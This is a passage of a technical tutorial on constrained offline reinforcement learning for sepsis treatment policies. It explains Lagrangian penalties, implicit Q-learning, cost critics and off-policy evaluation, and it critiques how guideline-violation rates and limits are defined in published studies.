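Multiplying every reward by 100 turns the gains into 20, 12 and 5. The policy for κ = 0.10 does not change, but λ must now lie between 12 and 20. This matters in sepsis because the AI Clinician uses rewards of +100 and −100, while Liang and colleagues use +1 and −1. A penalty of 30 on the larger scale corresponds to 0.3 on the smaller one.

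The size of λ also depends on how the cost is defined. In a stay of eighteen steps, one violation raises the average cost by 1/18, so a penalty of 30 points per violation is equivalent, apart from discounting, to a λ of 540 on the average cost. Readers can tell little from λ about how severely a method penalises violations unless the paper also reports the reward scale and the form of the cost.

The step size has to match the scale of the rewards too. If the rewards in the ten-group example are 100 times larger and η stays at 0.45, λ takes more than 200 updates, instead of two, to reach the right range. Training might end before then, with a policy that still exceeds the limit.

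### Implicit Q-learning

The ten-group example assumes that the gains are known, but with hospital records the learner has to estimate them. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does this without estimating the value of doses that nobody gave. Liang and colleagues apply it in three parts.

The action value Q(s,a) is fitted to recorded transitions by minimising

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².

IQL uses V(s′), a separate estimate of how good the next state is, where standard Q-learning would use the highest Q in that state.

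The state value V(s) comes from an expectile loss, which is a squared error with unequal weights:

|τ − 1[Q(s,a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s,a) − V(s))².

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, the loss is larger when V lies below Q than when it lies above by the same amount, so V moves towards the Q values of the better recorded actions. Suppose clinicians gave two doses equally often in some state, with Q values of 0.2 and 0.8. V is 0.5, the mean, when τ = 0.5, and 0.62 when τ = 0.7, the setting Liang and colleagues use. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.8, the Q value of the better recorded dose.

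The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and the policy maximises the average of

min(exp(A(s,a) / β), w_max) × log π(a|s).

The temperature β controls how far the policy departs from clinicians' practice, and w_max caps the weight of any single decision. Liang and colleagues report β = 3.0 and w_max = 20. With these values, the formula gives the two doses in the example weights of 0.87 and 1.06. If clinicians chose each dose half the time, the learned policy would choose the better one only 55 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent at β = 0.3.

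### Adding the penalty

The simplest way to penalize violations is to replace the reward r with r − λC(s,a)/T, where T is the number of steps, and run IQL as before. Recorded actions that broke a rule then have a lower advantage, and the policy imitates them less. Alternatively, the learner can estimate separate values for r and C and use the advantage A_r − λA_c. This avoids relearning the reward values every time λ changes.

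Weighted imitation responds only gradually to a penalty. Suppose the better dose in the example breaks a rule. In the ten-group example, any penalty above the gain of 0.6 would end the violation. Under weighted imitation with β = 0.3, a penalty of 0.7 per violation still leaves a 42 percent chance of the rule-breaking dose. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a penalty of about 1.5, or about 9.4 with β = 3.0, although the whole range from death to survival is only 2. In such a system, λ no longer measures how much benefit a violation must bring to be worthwhile, because its effect also depends on how closely the policy imitates clinicians.

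A more direct approach adds the constraint to the policy's training objective. Liang and colleagues define their constrained loss as the IQL loss plus λ(E[C̄] − κ), with κ = 0.10. They do not specify how they set λ or whose actions they average over, and the latter determines whether the term has any effect.

If the average covers the clinicians' recorded actions, it does not depend on the policy, so the penalty term has zero gradient and does not affect what the policy learns. Clinicians in this dataset broke the rules in 7.9 percent of decisions, which is below the 0.10 limit, so the update would also push λ to zero however many rules the learned policy broke. The constrained policy did break fewer rules than the unconstrained one, which suggests that the code averaged over the policy's actions or applied the penalty elsewhere.

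The penalty should instead use the policy's own action probabilities in each recorded state s:

C̄(s) = sum over all actions a of π(a|s) × C(s,a).

Suppose a clinician gave a permitted dose, but the policy would give a rule-breaking dose in the same state with probability 0.3. The recorded cost stays 0, but the policy's expected cost is 0.3, which training can reduce by lowering that probability. The expected cost is a sum over actions, so it is quick to calculate with the nine actions in Liang and colleagues' grid.

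Written rules have an advantage here over costs based on outcomes. A computer can check whether a high vasopressor dose at a MAP of 100 breaks a rule, even if no clinician ever gave that dose, because the answer depends only on the rule and the state. It cannot check in the same way whether the dose would have raised the patient's lactate above 4 mmol/L.

### Why recorded states are not enough

A check on recorded states still relies on the fluid totals that clinicians' treatment produced, which can cause large errors. Suppose a policy withholds fluid from every patient in step 1 and starts norepinephrine in every patient in step 2. In the records, clinicians had given 80 percent of these patients adequate fluid by step 2. Testing the rule "no vasopressors before adequate fluids" on the recorded states therefore finds violations in 20 percent of the step 2 decisions. If the policy had treated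 the patients, all of those decisions would have violated the rule.

A cost critic can correct this. It is a value function for violations instead of survival:

Q_c(s,a) = C(s,a) + γ × average of Q_c(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by the policy.

In the example, the critic learns from the 20 percent of patients who received too little fluid in step 1. In their records, withholding fluid leads to a state with a low running total, where giving norepinephrine, as the policy does, incurs a cost of 1. The critic propagates this cost back to the decision to withhold fluid, so it predicts a violation for every patient the policy treats this way. If γ is below 1, the critic slightly discounts the later violation, so the designer has to convert κ to the same scale. If clinicians had given all patients adequate fluid, the data would contain no such transitions and the critic would have to extrapolate.

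The other option is to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the policy in it. The model can generate states that are absent from the records, but it will be least reliable in those states.

### Three early algorithms

Le and colleagues presented their 2019 algorithm as the first approach to learning constrained policies from a fixed dataset. Each round works as follows:

1. Learn a policy for the combined objective at the current λ, using fitted Q iteration, an offline form of Q-learning.
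2. Estimate the policy's main objective and its constraint cost by fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which fits the policy's expected future reward or cost to recorded transitions.
3. Average all policies so far into one mixed policy, and average the multipliers as well.
4. Calculate how much either player could still gain by changing strategy. Stop if the gap is small enough.
5. Otherwise, raise or lower λ according to the estimated violation and start again.

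The recorded data may come from policies that break the constraints. The algorithm estimates each new policy's violations rather than reusing the violation rate in the records.

A bound, B, caps the sum of the multipliers to keep the updates stable. If B were 0.10 in the ten-group example, λ could never reach 0.12 and the policy would keep breaking the rule in group B. The printed formula for updating λ has a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower the penalty on a constraint when the policy violates it. The player who picks λ is supposed to raise the penalty in that case, so the sign should be plus.

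Step 1 is the main weakness for hospital data. Like ordinary Q-learning, fitted Q iteration can overestimate the benefit of rare doses, and it can also underestimate their guideline violations. Two algorithms from 2022 treat unfamiliar actions more conservatively.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu and colleagues, applies conservative regularisation to the values for both reward and cost. Conservative estimates err towards low reward and high cost for actions unlike those in the data, so a policy has little to gain from a dose that looks harmless only because nobody tried it. In sepsis, this caution could lead a policy to avoid a rarely used but correct treatment.

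COptiDICE, by Lee and colleagues, instead works with occupancies, which measure how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It estimates a correction w(s,a), the policy's frequency divided by the frequency in the records. The policy's cost is then the average of w(s,a) × C(s,a) over recorded decisions. If 8 percent of recorded decisions break a rule and the policy would make each of them half as often, each has w = 0.5 and the estimated violation rate is 4 percent. The corrections make the average depend on the policy, whereas an average over recorded actions alone is fixed. They also make the problem convex, so a learner can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But w has no finite value for decisions that never occur in the records, so the method can't estimate the cost of a policy that relies on them.

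### Newer approaches to the same trade-off

Recent methods have tried to make a policy less dependent on a single cost limit. Bai and colleagues train a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next recorded action from the patient's history, a target return and a target cost. A user can later request a different cost without retraining the network. The policy may still exceed the requested cost, because the network is trained to predict actions that match the target rather than to keep the cost below it. Bai and colleagues therefore add a Lagrangian penalty and update its coefficient from the current cost estimate.

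The analysis also shows when a requested combination of return and cost is unrealistic. The bound on the error is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the smallest share, across starting states, of recorded trajectories that achieved the combination. This factor is 12 if 10 percent of comparable patients survived without any violation and 102 if only 1 percent did, which makes the bound 8.5 times larger. The records may contain almost no very sick patients who survived with perfect compliance, so requesting that outcome for them may be unrealistic.

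Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do not use a multiplier in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They sort states by whether some policy could avoid every future violation. The policy learns to increase reward in states where this seems possible and to reduce violations in the rest. It never has to trade off the two aims for any decision in the training data, so there is no λ to tune.

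This approach suits costs on dangerous states better than guideline rules on actions. Some permitted treatment usually exists, so the method would classify nearly every state as one where the policy can avoid all violations. It would then aim for zero violations, even where a weak recommendation allows justified exceptions. Both of these 2026 methods were also tested on DSRL, a collection of control datasets with no hospital records.

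Keswani and colleagues also point out that errors in the estimated values have an exponential effect on the imitation weight, because the weight is an exponential function of the advantage. This applies directly to constrained IQL. With β = 0.3, overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the weight by 5.3. When the advantage is A_r − λA_c, the multiplier λ enlarges errors in the cost as well. Capping the weights limits the effect of these errors, but all actions that reach the cap then get the same weight.

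### Updating the multiplier in a simulator

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, June 2026) is a treatment benchmark that shows the multiplier working under easier conditions. It contains 770 simulators built from MIMIC-III, one for each sepsis patient. Each simulator predicts how six measurements respond to oxygen, vasopressors and fluid. It combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them to fit the patient's record.

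The cost counts up to three problems at each decision: a vasopressor dose above a cap, a lactate level of at least 4 mmol/L, and an oxygen saturation of 88 percent or less. The policy treats simulated patients for 2,048 steps, and the program measures the mean cost, c̄. It then applies the update from the start of this section with a limit of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05. If c̄ is 0.3, λ rises by 0.01.

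The policy learns from a normalised advantage:

A_λ = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0, only the reward counts. With λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and with λ = 9, the cost has 90 percent of the weight. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the policy from making ever larger jumps as λ grows, without changing which action ranks highest. In IQL, the same division would also move the policy closer to clinicians' practice, because it is equivalent to raising the temperature from β to β(1 + λ).

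Wang and colleagues tested two standard online algorithms, TRPO and PPO, with and without the multiplier. The table shows the average percentage of time that lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L in 70 test patients, with treatment decisions at fixed intervals. They trained each policy on the patient's own simulator, on a model of similar patients or on a model of the whole population, then tested it on the patient's own simulator.

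| Trained on | TRPO | TRPO with multiplier | PPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 93.2 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| Similar patients | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| The whole population | 91.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 90.8 |

The multiplier clearly helped only when training and testing used the same simulator, and in that case it left the average SOFA score almost unchanged. For a new patient, it made no consistent difference. Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary widely between patients, with standard deviations of 12 to 29 percentage points, and each policy comes from a single training run. The overall pattern is still expected, because λ enforces the limit only in the environment that supplies c̄. A hospital cannot train on a new patient's own simulator, because Wang and colleagues fit each simulator to the patient's full record.

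The simulator may also be wrong about treatment effects. Its physiological equations assume that vasopressors raise lactate and fluid lowers it, although the neural network can modify both effects. A policy may therefore meet the lactate limit partly by exploiting that assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that observational records cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

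With even an imperfect simulator, the program can run each new policy and measure c̄ again. Offline, it has to estimate c̄ from records of treatment that clinicians chose, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the policy differs more from theirs.

The benchmark's offline experiments do not test how well a multiplier handles this, because none of the offline learners uses one. They learned from data generated by a policy already trained with a multiplier. On ten test patients, that policy kept lactate below the threshold all the time. When trained on each patient's own data, guarded conservative Q-learning, which penalises actions far from the data, kept lactate below the threshold 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for an ordinary deep Q-network. Staying close to safe data preserved most of its safety. Hospital records lack this advantage because clinicians did not work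 under the limit.

### Oscillation, delay and errors in the cost estimate

The ten-group example assumed that the policy adapts fully each time the multiplier changes. A neural network policy adapts over many training steps, and the cost critic needs further training to estimate the new policy's violations. The multiplier update may therefore be based on violations that an older policy would have committed.

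In this example, a delay of two updates is enough to keep λ from settling. Without the delay, λ settled at 0.135 after two updates with κ = 0.10 and η = 0.45. If the policy always responds to the λ of two updates earlier, the violation rate stays at 30 percent for three rounds while λ keeps rising. λ overshoots to 0.315, the policy stops breaking the rule even in group A, and λ then falls too far. After that, λ cycles between 0.09 and 0.225, and the violation rate moves between 0 and 20 percent.

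The average rate over a full cycle is exactly 10 percent, so a training log that reports only averages would not show the problem. A hospital usually receives the final policy, and in three rounds out of ten that policy has a rate of 20 percent. A step size one tenth as large solves the problem here: λ settles at about 0.13 after 21 updates, even with the delay. Le and colleagues avoid most of the delay by learning and evaluating a policy from scratch in each round, which takes far more computation. They also return the average of all policies instead of the last one.

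Errors in the cost estimate are harder to notice because λ can settle normally. If the estimate misses half of all violations, a true rate of 20 percent is estimated as 10 percent, so λ stops rising and the policy continues to break the rule in groups A and B. If the estimate is twice the true rate, λ rises until nobody in group A gets the beneficial exception. More training corrects neither error because the update can only bring the estimated rate to the limit.

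Training also tends to make underestimates worse. When λ is high, training favors actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose cost has been underestimated. A written rule prevents this error in the cost of a single decision in a correctly recorded state, because the program calculates that cost instead of learning it. The predicted cost of later decisions can still be underestimated, because it depends on which states the policy's treatment would lead to.

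## Measuring benefit and violations without treating patients

### Why the records do not hold the answer

A hospital record shows how a patient fared under the doses that clinicians gave. If a new policy would have chosen a different dose at hour 4, the later measurements, doses and outcome might have been different, and the record doesn't include what would have happened. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's results from data collected under another. It usually estimates the policy's value, which *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines as the expected total reward when that policy makes the decisions. The same methods can estimate violations if the violation cost replaces the reward.

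Evaluating a policy only on patients whose treatment happened to match it leaves few long stays to study. If clinicians agree with the policy on 70 percent of decisions, independently at each step, they agree throughout 34 percent of three-step stays but only 0.16 percent of eighteen-step stays, or about 8 in 5,000. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply by the system's developers to critics, concedes that little can be inferred where clinicians and the policy differ, whichever was right.

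### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns to predict the return when a patient in state s receives action a and the new policy makes every later decision. It starts from an arbitrary guess, Q₀, and repeats a regression. Each round finds the function Qₖ₊₁ that minimises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of

(Qₖ₊₁(s,a) − [r + γ × sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) × Qₖ(s′,a′)])².

At the last step of a stay there is no next state, so the target is just r. Each round carries the outcome one step further back, and an eighteen-step stay needs at least eighteen rounds. The estimated value is then the average prediction at the patients' first states, s₁:

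V(π) = average over patients of [sum over a of π(a|s₁) × Q(s₁,a)].

Unlike Q-learning, FQE uses the new policy's own action probabilities in the next state instead of the largest Q, because that policy is fixed.

FQE is weakest for actions that the policy would take but clinicians did not. Suppose that in the next state the policy gives dose A with probability 0.8 and dose B with probability 0.2. Many patients received A, and its Q is 0.6. Nobody received B, so the network extrapolates. If it guesses −0.5 for B, the target with γ = 0.99 is 0.38, and if it guesses 0.9, the target is 0.65. No recorded transition shows which guess is better. An FQE score therefore depends on how often the policy chooses actions that are missing from the data. This applies to the 0.679 that Liang and colleagues report for their policy on MIMIC-III, against 0.528 for clinicians.

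### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) does not predict outcomes. It takes the observed returns and gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. If μ is the behaviour policy, the weight of patient i is a product over the steps of the stay:

wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)].

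With Gᵢ as the patient's observed return, the estimate is

V(π) = (sum of wᵢ × Gᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ).

In an example with three patients and three decisions each, the policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to choose each dose recorded for the first patient, so that patient's weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For the other two patients, the probabilities are equal and the weights are 1. If the first patient and one of the others survived (return +1) and the third died (return −1), the estimate is (8 + 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If the first patient had died instead, it would be −0.8.

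The effective sample size (ESS) measures this dependence on a few patients:

ESS = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²).

Here it is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, although the data contain three patients. Equal weights would give 3.

The weights become more uneven as stays get longer, since a ratio of 2 at each of eighteen steps multiplies to 262,144. Large databases do not necessarily solve this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates policies for drugs against blood clots after stroke and reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for 44,894 patients. That is 0.21 percent, while the paper cites 10 percent as a common minimum for reliable estimates. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

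WIS also requires μ, the probability that clinicians would give a particular dose. The records show only the dose given, so researchers estimate μ by fitting a model of clinicians' behaviour, and errors in that model carry over to the weights.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the FQE value and adding a weighted sum of its prediction errors on recorded transitions. If either the predictions or the weights are right, the estimate is roughly right in a large sample. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), these estimators still depend on the effective sample size, and an inaccurate model of clinicians' behaviour introduces bias.

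The methods can give very different numbers for the same policy. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report these values on held-out patients:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| WIS | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The learned policy scores higher than the clinicians' policy on all three estimators, by 0.30 to 0.66. The clinicians' value should be close to the average return in the records, but the WIS and FQE estimates of it differ by about 9. Unless they use different scales, at least one is off by 4.5 or more, about seven times the largest advantage in the table.

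The ranking of policies can change with the evaluation method. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Random policies outperformed the learned ones under some combinations of evaluation method and reward.

### Two quantities called the violation rate

A claim that a policy breaks the rules in 5 percent of decisions can refer to either of two quantities.

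- The recorded-state rate is the share of recorded states in which the policy would break a rule. For each state, a program adds up the probabilities of the rule-breaking actions, then averages over all states.
- The treatment-course rate is the share of decisions that would break a rule if the policy treated the patients from the start. The limit κ applies to this rate, because the constraint averages over patients whom the policy would treat.

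The recorded-state violation rate can be computed without estimating treatment effects. It is exact for those patients if the recorded inputs and the encoded rule are correct. Festor and colleagues counted hazardous decisions this way.

The treatment-course rate depends on how patients would respond. Suppose 100 patients have a MAP of 52 at step 1, and the rule requires treatment whenever MAP is below 55. The policy treats everyone at step 1 but fails to treat patients whose MAP is still below 55 at step 2. Clinicians treated a random half of the patients at step 1. MAP stayed below 55 in 5 of the 50 treated patients and in 40 of the 50 untreated ones.

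| | Violations at step 1 | Violations at step 2 | Rate over 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checked on the recorded states | 0 | 45 | 22.5% |
| Policy treats the patients itself | 0 | 10 | 5% |

With κ = 0.10, we would reject this policy based on its recorded-state rate, even though it meets the limit when used. The recorded-state rate can also be too low. In the earlier example, a policy withheld fluid and then started norepinephrine, and most of its violations did not appear in the recorded states.

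Importance weights can give the correct rate in this example. At step 1, the policy treats with probability 1 and clinicians treat with probability 0.5, so treated patients get a weight of 2 and untreated patients get a weight of 0. Of the 50 treated patients, 5 had a MAP below 55 at step 2, so the rate is 10 percent for that step and 5 percent over both steps.

Because the rules are written down, the violation rate is somewhat easier to estimate than survival. To estimate the rate at step t, the evaluator needs weights only for the actions before t, which determine the state the patient has reached. The program can check the policy's action at step t directly against the rules. Early in a stay, the weights contain few ratios and the estimate can be fairly good, but by step 18 they contain seventeen, which tends to make it less reliable.

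The alternatives are a cost critic, which is FQE applied to the violation cost, and a model of how patients respond, such as the simulators of Wang and colleagues. But a learned model has its own errors. *ClinSDT* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies by predicted changes in SAPS-II, a severity-of-illness score. Over ten steps on MIMIC-III, its policy scores +8.75 and the best competing method scores +2.94. But each method uses its own forecasting model, and the paper warns that the values are not on a shared independent scale. A policy could score higher because its forecasts are more optimistic.

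### When learning and evaluation share an error

Testing on held-out patients guards against a policy that has only fitted chance results in its training patients, but it does not remove errors that affect the whole database.

Suppose half the patients in the same recorded state are mildly ill and half are severely ill, but the data don't record the difference. Survival is 95 percent in the mild group and 65 percent in the severe group, with or without a vasopressor. Clinicians tell the groups apart at the bedside and give the drug only to the severely ill. The records then show 95 percent survival without the drug and 65 percent with it, so a learned policy withholds it from everyone. FQE predicts 95 percent survival for this policy. WIS does too, because it gives untreated patients a weight of 2 and treated patients a weight of 0. The policy's true survival rate is 80 percent, and it would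 be lower if the drug helped the severely ill. Evaluating the policy on records of new patients from the same hospital would reproduce the error.

Something similar may have happened in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One of its policies chose no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did, yet scored higher than they did in the evaluation. The paper suggests that untreated patients may simply have been healthier.

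For this reason, disagreement between estimators is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right. In the stroke registry, the doubly robust and FQE estimates of the learned policy's value differed by 0.055 under the ordinary reward, well above the study's tolerance of 0.02. They differed by 0.007 under a reward adjusted for differences between patients.

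Constrained learning adds another source of error. Training adjusts the multiplier to bring the cost critic's estimate of the violation rate to the limit κ, so using the same critic to evaluate the final policy will give an estimate near κ whatever the true rate is. A separately fitted critic would not repeat the first critic's chance errors, but any bias in the records would still affect both.

Choosing the policy with the best score from many candidates also tends to overstate how good it is. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Komorowski and colleagues learned a policy for each of 500 ways of clustering the states and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. If 500 equally good policies had independent estimates with the same standard error, the one with the highest estimate would appear about three standard errors better than it is. Komorowski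 and colleagues later tested their chosen policy on data from other hospitals, which avoids this particular bias.

### What confidence intervals leave out

Most of these studies compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing patients at random with replacement, recalculating the estimate, and repeating. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluates its policy by WIS on 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients, with 10,000 bootstrap samples. More samples make the interval's endpoints more stable but add no information about patients. If one patient carries most of the weight, about 37 percent of the samples omit that patient, and no sample can include a heavily weighted patient who never entered the database.

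The AI Clinician's developers acknowledge that WIS can be biased in finite samples, so a bootstrap interval around a WIS estimate may also be biased.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) gives a numerical example of how much the assumptions matter. It uses two estimators of a SOFA-based outcome, where lower is better, for MIMIC-III sepsis patients under simple intravenous (IV) treatment policies. One estimator allows for hidden actions, which are treatment decisions missing from the data.

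| Policy | Standard estimator (95% interval) | Allowing for hidden actions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give IV treatment | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
| Never give IV treatment | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

The standard estimator shows no clear difference between the policies. The other shows a clear advantage for treatment, and its estimate of 62.10 lies outside the standard estimator's interval for the same policy. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which set of assumptions is right.

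### A language-model policy on 500 test patients

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) report unusually full diagnostics in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. In their system, R-LLMC, a language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid. The system draws eight candidates from this distribution. A critic trained on the same principle as IQL then ranks them by estimated value, favoring those on which its two value estimates roughly agree. The system recommends the highest-ranked candidate.

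An evaluator needs the exact probability of each recommendation to calculate importance ratios. R-LLMC supplies this probability, unlike a language model that answers in free text. It recommends action a with probability F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸, where F(a) is the total probability of a and all actions ranked below it, and F⁻(a) is the total for only the lower-ranked actions. For example, if the language model gives the top-ranked dose a probability of 0.3, R-LLMC recommends it with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. If clinicians also gave that dose 30 percent of the time, the importance ratio is 3.1, and ten such decisions in a row would produce a weight above 90,000.

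Pei and colleagues trained the system on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients, validated it on 450 more and tested it on 500. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, so with γ = 0.99 every true value lies between −1 and 1. They fitted the FQE models separately from the critic that selects doses.

| Policy | Doubly robust value | FQE value | ESS (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (fitted model) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
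| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Neural SARSA-Q, a simpler learned policy | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The doubly robust advantage of R-LLMC over clinicians is 0.214, with a 95 percent interval of 0.091 to 0.300, and R-LLMC also scores higher than clinicians under FQE. But by the end of the stays, one test patient accounts for two thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues also capped each ratio at 20 in either direction, which affected 47 percent of them, though removing the cap barely changed the estimate. For random doses, the doubly robust estimate is −1.498, which is impossible. The doubly robust and FQE estimates also differ on whether SARSA-Q is better or worse than the clinicians.

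Recommendations that differ sharply from clinicians' choices don't fully explain the low ESS. A small neural network that only imitated clinicians had an ESS of 2.5, because slight differences from the fitted behaviour model multiply over a stay. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two estimators as more informative than either one alone, but note that both use the same FQE predictions. With so few effective patients, the weighted correction is a poor check on those predictions.

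The clinicians' value is a better check because it can be calculated approximately from the records. In the test set, 84.8 percent of patients survived and the average stay had between nine and ten decisions, which gives an average return of about 0.64. FQE's estimate is 0.567, about 0.07 lower. That error is more than half of FQE's estimated advantage for R-LLMC, which is 0.118. The error may partly cancel when the two policies are compared, but only if FQE's errors are similar for both.

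The intervals are also too narrow. The bootstrap holds the fitted models fixed, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, and it resamples survivors and deaths separately, so every resample has the same mortality. The interval around the clinicians' doubly robust value extends about 0.02 on each side, but chance variation in the number of deaths among 500 patients would widen that to about 0.06.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues evaluated only the vasopressor decisions. They mixed each new policy with the clinicians' behaviour until the importance weights met minimum standards in validation. R-LLMC's advantage there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Mixing would also shrink a real benefit, so this result does not refute the Boston one, but the benefit is no longer clear when the data support the comparison better.

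The study did not evaluate treatment against guidelines, although the recorded-state rate would be easy to compute from the exact probabilities. This evaluation matters because a policy with a high estimated value can still make questionable recommendations. In one of the study's illustrations, R-LLMC recommends the highest fluid level for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a large amount of fluid, and a hypothetical reviewer lowers the dose.

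### From an estimate to a trial

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six steps. Researchers first justify the states, actions and rewards, and then ask whether the records can support the comparison. Third, they estimate the policy's value. Fourth, they run stress tests, for example with different rewards, patient groups or assumptions about unmeasured illness. The last two steps are prospective studies and monitoring after deployment.

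Zhao recommends reporting estimates from at least two kinds of estimator, along with uncertainty intervals, the effective sample size (ESS) and the share of decisions outside reliable data support, all calculated on patients whose data were not used for tuning. Disagreement between estimators should be reported as a finding. For a guideline-constrained policy, the report should also include both violation rates, each clearly labelled.

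The prospective work begins with silent deployment, in which the policy makes recommendations from live data but clinicians do not see them. This reveals late laboratory results, wrong units and other faults that may not appear in a cleaned database. It also measures the recorded-state rate under real conditions, but not the treatment-course rate, because clinicians still choose every dose and so determine which states the patients reach.

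In limited decision support, clinicians see the recommendations and may accept, change, delay or ignore them. The patient's treatment then follows a joint policy of clinician and program, which can break rules more or less often than the program alone. Zhao therefore asks studies to specify when clinicians can override the program and how the analysis handles those overrides.

A controlled trial can directly measure both the benefit and the treatment-course rate of this joint policy, but measuring the benefit takes many more patients. Estimating a violation rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent decisions. A few hundred patients could supply these, even allowing for similar decisions within a stay. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15 to 13 percent requires about 4,700 patients in each group.

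## Choosing the permitted violation rate

### Decisions, stays and discounted sums

The limit κ can apply to the average violation rate per decision, the total number of violations over a stay, or a discounted sum of violations, so the same value of κ means something different in each case. If a designer accepts violations in 10 percent of decisions and every stay has 18 four-hour steps, κ is 0.1 as a per-decision average but 1.8 as an undiscounted total per stay.

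| Unit | Conversion | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | κ | 0.10 |
| Expected violations per stay | κ × 18 | 1.8 |
| Discounted sum with γ = 0.99 | κ × (1 − γ¹⁸) / (1 − γ) | 1.65 |

If the designer enters 0.10 into an algorithm that limits the discounted sum, the limit is more than 16 times too strict. The formula for an infinite series, κ / (1 − γ), gives a limit of 10, which allows six times as many violations as intended.

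The discounted conversion also assumes that violations occur evenly over the stay. A policy that breaks a rule at step 1 in every patient and again at step 2 in 80 percent of them has a discounted sum of 1.79, which exceeds the limit. A policy that breaks the rule at step 17 in 80 percent of patients and at step 18 in all of them has a sum of 1.52. Both policies break a rule in 10 percent of decisions. Rules on initial fluid apply in the first hours, so discounting makes the limit stricter for them than for later rules. Since every stay has a last step, the designer can avoid this by leaving the cost undiscounted.

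An average of 1.8 violations per stay can be spread across many patients or concentrated in a few. If every decision had an independent 10 percent chance of breaking a rule, 85 percent of patients would experience at least one violation. If the policy instead broke a rule at every decision for one patient in ten, only those 10 percent would.

### Stays and steps of different lengths

Many stays end before step 18 because the patient dies or leaves intensive care. Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that methods built on short, fixed-length data generalise poorly to stays of varying length. A single reward at the end of a long stay gives the learner little guidance, so they add intermediate rewards based on APACHE II, a severity-of-illness score. Varying length also complicates a limit on the violation rate, because the rate depends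 on what the designer divides the violations by.

Suppose one patient leaves after 4 steps with one violation, and another stays for 18 steps with none.

| Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the two patients' own rates | 12.5% |
| All violations divided by all decisions | 4.5% |
| Each patient's violations divided by 18, then averaged | 2.8% |

With κ = 0.10, the policy fails on the first calculation and passes on the other two. The first weights every patient equally, and the second weights every decision equally. The third counts the steps after death or discharge as complying with the rules.

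Liang and colleagues define the average cost in the third way, as a sum over 18 steps divided by 18, although their MIMIC-III stays average 12.2 steps. Taken literally, their limit of 0.10 allows an average of 1.8 violations per stay, or 14.8 percent of the policy's decisions.

A limit on violations per stay is strictest for patients who stay longest, and a policy can meet it more easily if its patients die early. The reward for survival counteracts this incentive, but limiting the rate of violations per actual decision avoids the problem.

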